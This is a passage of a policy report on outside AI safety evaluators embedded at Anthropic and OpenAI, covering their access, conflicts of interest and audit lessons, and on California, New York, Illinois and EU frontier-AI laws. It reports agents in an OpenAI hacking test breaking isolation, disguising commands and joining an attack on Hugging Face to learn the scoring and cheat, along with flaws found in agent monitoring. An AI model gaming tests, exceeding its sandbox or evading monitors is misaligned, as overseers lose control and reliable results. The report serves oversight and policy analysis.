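METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

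Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits to METR's researchers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the same three subjects as grounds for redaction, presumably because METR's staff could come across them anyway. The exclusion of architecture is the most troublesome, because a model designed to do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be harder to monitor, and details of that design could be both a trade secret and important to safety.

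These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR saying its report will describe the limits of its work.

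Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this comparison works against the company, because big banks have whole teams of examiners. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR researcher. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, especially if Anthropic's staff tell them where to look, as the company is encouraging its staff to do. But if METR doesn't mention a subject, it may not have examined it.

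Another weakness in the comparison is that METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't ask them to leave.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. That gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic during the review, even if nobody intends this.

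Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models, try to make them misbehave and assess whether they act as intended. The arrangement is at an early stage, and Accenture has narrower access and publication rights than METR. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A year earlier, OpenAI's outside testers had far less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated both the tester's results and the contract terms as OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester who thought the terms were unfair could have broken the contract by describing them.

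OpenAI tried a more open arrangement for three weeks from 21 July 2026, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR could, however, discuss redactions in the Hugging Face report it was writing for OpenAI during the same weeks.

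On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI's intentions, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover.
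- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour.

Under Apollo's terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely on the grounds that a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

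Suppose an engineer told Apollo that the release team had skipped a cyberattack test. Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It could look for the test's log, if that fell within its access, or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim and report any refusal. This restriction is a reasonable protection against rumour. But Apollo must also inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't already approved, which might deter an engineer who feared being dismissed for speaking up.

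The table compares all seven arrangements. Where the companies have not made a term clear, it is marked as unclear.

| Evaluator | Main access | Duration | Who pays | Who decides on publication | Public dispute over redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and staff | Unclear | METR | METR | Allowed |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models, for testing | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
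| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | One review | Unclear, possibly SecureBio | Anthropic | No stated right |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Unclear | Apollo, after redactions | Can explain their effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Data and saved versions of the model from one training run | Unclear | METR | METR, after redactions | Unclear |
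| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment evaluations and selected models | Six weeks | Unclear | Transluce, but not on internal-only models | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | Unclear | Unclear | Goodfire, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

### Does OpenAI's pilot meet Altman's pledge?

Altman promised "employee-like access". OpenAI says it has given assessors "deep access", including some of the same resources its researchers have, such as source code, training data and saved versions of unreleased models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

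Many AI safety researchers think this falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can meet. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

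OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation is new and has no standards yet. It expects to deepen these relationships over time, and says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). It has presented the pilot as a first phase and linked it to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. OpenAI also had good reason to be careful, because an evaluator who works at several labs could carry secrets between them, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

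The phrase "employee-like" is also vaguer than it sounds, because employees don't all have the same access. Many OpenAI employees probably can't see the code for the company's largest training run, so an assessor with access to it may know more about that run than most of the staff.

On balance, the critics are right about the pledge as Altman worded it. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week and read the discussion about it, and these assessors mostly can't. METR's access at Anthropic shows that a frontier lab can offer more. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work there will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions.

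None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter. This is the biggest gap in what the assessors will examine. Apollo could do excellent work on deceptive models and never learn that OpenAI had skipped a test it had promised to run. If OpenAI has an assessor check its compliance in 2027, and lets the assessor talk to anyone, the pilot will look like the first stage of keeping the promise.

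### What evaluators have found

The most detailed public findings concern the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a test of hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete honestly. This explanation is much more useful than one from OpenAI alone, because readers would have had reason to suspect that OpenAI had left out the worst details.

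Evaluators have also found weaknesses in safeguards. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and a METR researcher found several in Anthropic's monitoring while spending three weeks testing part of it in early 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. When an audit ends before the repairs are made, outsiders have only the company's word that the problems were fixed.

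Outside advice sometimes changes a lab's methods before a release. In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. It asked outside assessors to criticise its experiments and changed some of the experiments in response. It also published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions, so readers can judge whether it ignored good advice.

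Reassuring results need more caution. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026 and summarised in *Scheming research*, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. The attack on Hugging Face began two days later, during an evaluation that used GPT-5.6 Sol together with an unreleased internal model. This doesn't prove Apollo wrong, because Apollo was comparing one model with others, while the attack involved hundreds of agents working together, and the internal model may have contributed more to it. But anyone who had read the finding as a general assurance about OpenAI's systems would have been badly misled.

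METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September was similarly narrow. It covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly excluded whether the model follows its developers' intentions. In October and November METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and it is investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations.

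Google and Meta have also let evaluators in, taking part with Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside a lab might start operating outside its control. METR reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

### Who pays the evaluators

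OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and says that payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out direct payment for favorable results, but assessors still have a conflict of interest because the lab also decides whom to hire next time, and a harsh report could lose them future work.

Other business between the two companies makes the conflict worse. An auditor might earn $5 million a year from evaluating a lab and $50 million from helping customers use the lab's products. Even if it could quickly replace the evaluation work with work for another lab, a hostile report could cost it the other $50 million. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going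 rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet. Accenture may do good technical work for Anthropic, but the public should give a favourable report from Faculty less weight than one from METR.

Goodfire's role is closer to that of a useful contractor than an auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. However, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Turning down that much money suggests some independence.

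METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates (METR's *Featured Research*). In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donor funding removes the need to please a client, but donors have interests too. At the listing price, $71 million would equal about 0.16% of the shares Anthropic has reserved to match its employees' gifts to charity. An evaluator that kept such shares would lose money if it published a finding that hurt Anthropic's share price. It could avoid this conflict by selling the shares at once, or by refusing gifts from people whose wealth depends on a lab.

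Wijk and colleagues admitted that METR can do this work only as long as labs keep inviting it in. No source of funding solves this problem, because an evaluator with plenty of money but no legal right of access still has to consider whether labs will invite it back.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest for more than a century. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding debts for years while Andersen failed to challenge it.

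In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It required a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, to hire the auditor, and the partner in charge to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to labs, and that people who move between a lab and an auditor wait before working on that lab's audits.

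These reforms improved auditing without making it reliable. The PCAOB found that in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. It is still high for a profession with detailed standards and legal liability, neither of which AI evaluators have yet.

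The case of the German payments company Wirecard shows the risk of an auditor relying on its client for evidence. Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. According to the *Financial Times*, its auditor, EY, had for years accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the cash directly with the bank. An AI auditor who accepts a lab's own summary of its test logs takes much the same risk.

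Financial auditors can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but for many claims about AI safety, nobody outside the lab can provide confirmation. Cloud providers could confirm some claims about computing use, but Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so an auditor would want to check their figures as well.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Labs could instead pay into a common fund, which an independent body could use to hire evaluators. No evaluator would then depend on the approval of a single lab. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% of their revenue would raise about $108 million a year, enough to pay for several organisations of METR's size.

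A regulator could go further and choose the auditor itself. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements as a check. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

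The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developers. An auditor of AI models who is paid a fixed fee might do less work if nobody can repeat it.

Assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations have its experience. A regulator that excluded everyone with a recent tie to a lab might exclude most of the people who know how to do the job. A sensible first step would be to let labs keep choosing their main evaluator while an independent body picks a second one to repeat part of the work. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first, which only the lab can grant at present.

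## Laws that make commitments binding

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to do some of what they had previously only promised to do. The three states have much the same rules. A large developer must publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents, and it faces a penalty if it doesn't, but it writes most of the policy itself.

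### How a policy becomes a duty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

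The most important requirement in SB 53 is that developers comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test before every release, and the release team skips the test, under SB 53 it has broken the law as well as its word, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the developer also claims in its published report on the model that the test took place, that is a second violation, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

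The developer has to publish this report by the day it releases the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, developers can change their frameworks without anyone's consent. They have 30 days to publish a major change and their reasons for it, so a developer could drop a test, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It removed the pause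 pledge from that policy two months later, which probably did not expose it to penalties under SB 53.

### Who is covered

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A run of that size costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the assumptions used earlier. On the same assumptions, Grok 4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations and would be covered, while the Swiss model Apertus used about a sixteenth of the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

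The main duties, including the framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue of companies under common control counts too, so Google DeepMind would qualify even with no revenue of its own.

A start-up that raised $5 billion and trained a huge model before selling anything would not count as a large developer under the act. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty clause, like the one in Illinois's law, mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what the attorney general could do if the start-up ignored these duties.

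### What counts as an incident

In California, developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
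- a catastrophic risk, such as an AI-run cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

As far as the public knows, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if it counted as deception. Some agents disguised their commands, and the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not deception. But OpenAI could have argued that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so one of the most serious known incidents at an AI lab may fall outside the duty to report.

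Amendments to SB 53 narrowed its definition of an incident by limiting some categories to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The public learns little from these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. The exemption also covers the summaries that large developers send the office, normally every three months, about the risks of using their models internally.

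### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold instead. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

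New York's final RAISE Act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The state is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to administer the act. Large developers will help pay for the office, which can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Staff who work only on the act are more likely to notice missing or evasive reports.

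Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, largely copies California's law but also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act, describe any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

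An auditor with these rights could ask for the log of the cyberattack test and discover that there wasn't one. None of the four assessors at OpenAI is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, so the Illinois audit would fill an important gap. But the audit would mainly check whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term. The ban presumably covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it might not cover Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

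Illinois will also collect some information about who funds the labs. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. A private company has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so OpenAI would have to list Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. A listed company only has to name owners of at least 50%, so Anthropic won't have to name Amazon or Google, though its prospectus already gives their stakes. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day.

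### California's rules for assessors

California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In September 2026 it passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise the state recognises. The agency will consider whether the auditors are independent of the companies they assess, and must create procedures for withdrawing recognition. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

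A developer might still want such an audit because it could help in court. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. The developer could use a good audit to show that it had been careful, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never examined the safeguard that failed.

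AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits. SB 813 defines these as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so voluntary work like METR's at Anthropic may fall outside this definition. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

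The independence rule is broader than Illinois's. An auditor can't audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship with that company that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Accenture would have much more trouble meeting this standard. However, the legislature weakened the bill's limits on auditors working for the companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could be lenient in the hope of an offer soon afterward.

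### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries such risk. There is no revenue threshold, so a start-up with no sales can be covered. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

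In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that details how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it have 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to make a first report of a serious incident. They must also use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

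The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. An official with these powers could investigate a skipped test without the lab's invitation. No American state agency has comparable powers under the three frontier laws.

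| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside check | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | None required | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | State office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
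| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | State agency | Not applicable | Loss of recognition |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | State agency | Not applicable | Removal from the register, and referral for enforcement |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

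### A fine against a delay

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. The table compares the maximum fines with this figure.

| Fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.0044% | 23 minutes |
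| EU maximum | about $2 billion | 3% | 11 days |

As calculated earlier, delaying a model by 30 days for a test costs Anthropic about $280 million if the model would raise its sales by 5%. The expected fine and reputational damage must add up to more than that to make waiting worthwhile. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine in California is

$$0.5 \times \$1 \text{ million} = \$0.5 \text{ million}$$

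The other $279.5 million would have to come from Anthropic's concern for its reputation. In the EU, the expected fine would be about $1 billion at the maximum rate, enough to make waiting worthwhile even if Anthropic didn't care about its reputation. But if the model would raise sales by 20%, waiting would cost about $1.1 billion, slightly more than the expected fine.

The EU figure may make the law look stronger than it is. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and the 3% applies to the previous year's revenue, which is much lower than current revenue at a company growing this fast.

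State fines could add up, because the laws cap them "per violation" without defining how to count violations. An attorney general might count every missed test and every false statement separately. But in Illinois, even if detection were certain, it would take about 94 violations to reach $280 million. The $10 million fine in the earlier version of New York's law would not have changed much either, since Anthropic earns that in 77 minutes.

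The three state laws therefore rely mainly on deterrents other than the fine. A lawsuit by an attorney general is public, and customers and investors will take it more seriously than a complaint from a campaign group. Managers may also be more reluctant to break a law than a promise, even when the fine is trivial. For a company without that reluctance, $1 million is a small expense for skipping a test.

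### Employees as a source of evidence

An attorney general can't sue over a skipped test without learning of it, and employees are the most likely source. But Piper (2024), in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars in some cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

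Sam Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. He also said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, skipping a safety test was often legal in 2024.

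SB 53 partly solves this problem. Because a developer must now follow its framework, an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the law. The act forbids contracts that stop covered employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about such a breach, or about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also forbids retaliation. Large developers must let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update those who do every month. They must also share the reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

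In California, an employee who has suffered retaliation can sue. If the evidence shows that the employee's report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer has to meet the heavy burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois bans the same kinds of contract and retaliation, but its act doesn't contain this rule on proof. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the Illinois act also expressly creates no private right to sue.

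The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who sees the missing log must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. The act protects reports only to government authorities and certain people inside the company, not to journalists or outside evaluators.

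The omission of evaluators could matter at OpenAI, where two of the three safety researchers dismissed in 2026 linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. This is their side of a dispute and doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if a court fully accepted their explanation, SB 53 might not help them, because talking to an evaluator is not the same as reporting to the attorney general. Labs are now inviting evaluators in to learn what employees know, so legislators could usefully add evaluators to the list.

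### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

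The accord goes further than SB 53, which does not require an auditor, but a company that dismissed its auditor after a critical report would face no penalty under the accord. Starting in 2028, Illinois could fine a large developer that went without an audit. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but that person will need legal power to find out whether a company has kept its commitments.

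The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to hold AI developers to their commitments, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers even without a law on AI. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. An inquiry can force companies to produce internal documents, though it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

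State governors and legislators have presented their laws as a substitute for federal ones. At the signing in Illinois, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it binds nobody. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

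Congress could still override that standard. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation, shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the Justice Department can ask a court to strike the law down.

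California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Department of Defense could therefore, in principle, use contract terms to override a developer's duties under the act. Both California and Illinois would let developers follow suitable federal rules on reporting incidents instead of the state's, but Illinois would accept only federal rules that also require independent audits.

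People harmed by a model can't use the state laws to collect a penalty from its developer, so they have to rely on older law. No court has yet upheld the allegations of the advocacy groups suing Anthropic and other developers over catastrophic risk. These groups may struggle to show a specific injury, because courts are generally more willing to compensate people for a disaster than to decide whether a company has made one too likely. A patient whose hospital lost the use of its computers in an AI-assisted attack would have a clearer injury, but would need to prove that the model had caused it.

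### Costs and large companies

Critics object that safety laws burden small companies and protect large ones. Compliance does have fixed costs. If audits, reports and lawyers cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%.

The revenue threshold addresses much of this objection, because developers below it are exempt from the most expensive duties. The three state laws are also so similar that complying with all of them should cost far less than three times as much as complying with one. The objection is stronger against the EU's stricter duties, which depend on compute instead of revenue.

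These laws may hurt small auditors more than small developers. California officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors covered this equally through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit with more expertise in AI might leave the market. Illinois legislators expect enough auditors to be available. State Representative Daniel Didech cited both specialist firms and large accounting firms in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

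The large labs have helped shape these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Illinois legislators changed their bill partly in response to its concerns, clarifying what auditors must examine and how they should protect secrets. Consulting companies is reasonable because they often know which rules would be unworkable, but they also have reason to support rules they already meet. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. A law based on those frameworks can hold the leading labs to their current practice and force careless rivals to catch up, but it is unlikely to make the leaders much safer.

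### Standards that companies write

The most serious objection to the state laws is that they punish developers for breaking rules they wrote themselves. A lab that promises 30 days of testing and completes 25 has broken the law, while a lab that promises "appropriate testing" and completes two days probably hasn't. Lawyers at the first lab may therefore advise it to promise less next year.

Publication partly limits this effect. Researchers can compare frameworks and point out the vague ones, customers may prefer a lab with specific promises, and an obviously empty framework might not count as compliant. But the act mostly requires developers to describe their approach, which a company can do at length without committing to much.

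Legislators had reason to leave the standards to companies, because tests go out of date quickly and a statute that required today's tests might force labs to keep running them after they stopped being useful. A regulator could avoid this by setting a short list of minimum tests and revising it every year, while leaving labs free to promise more. New York's new office may be the state authority best placed to try this, if its rulemaking power extends that far. It would need technical staff who can tell a useful test from an easy one, and many of the people with that skill work for the labs.
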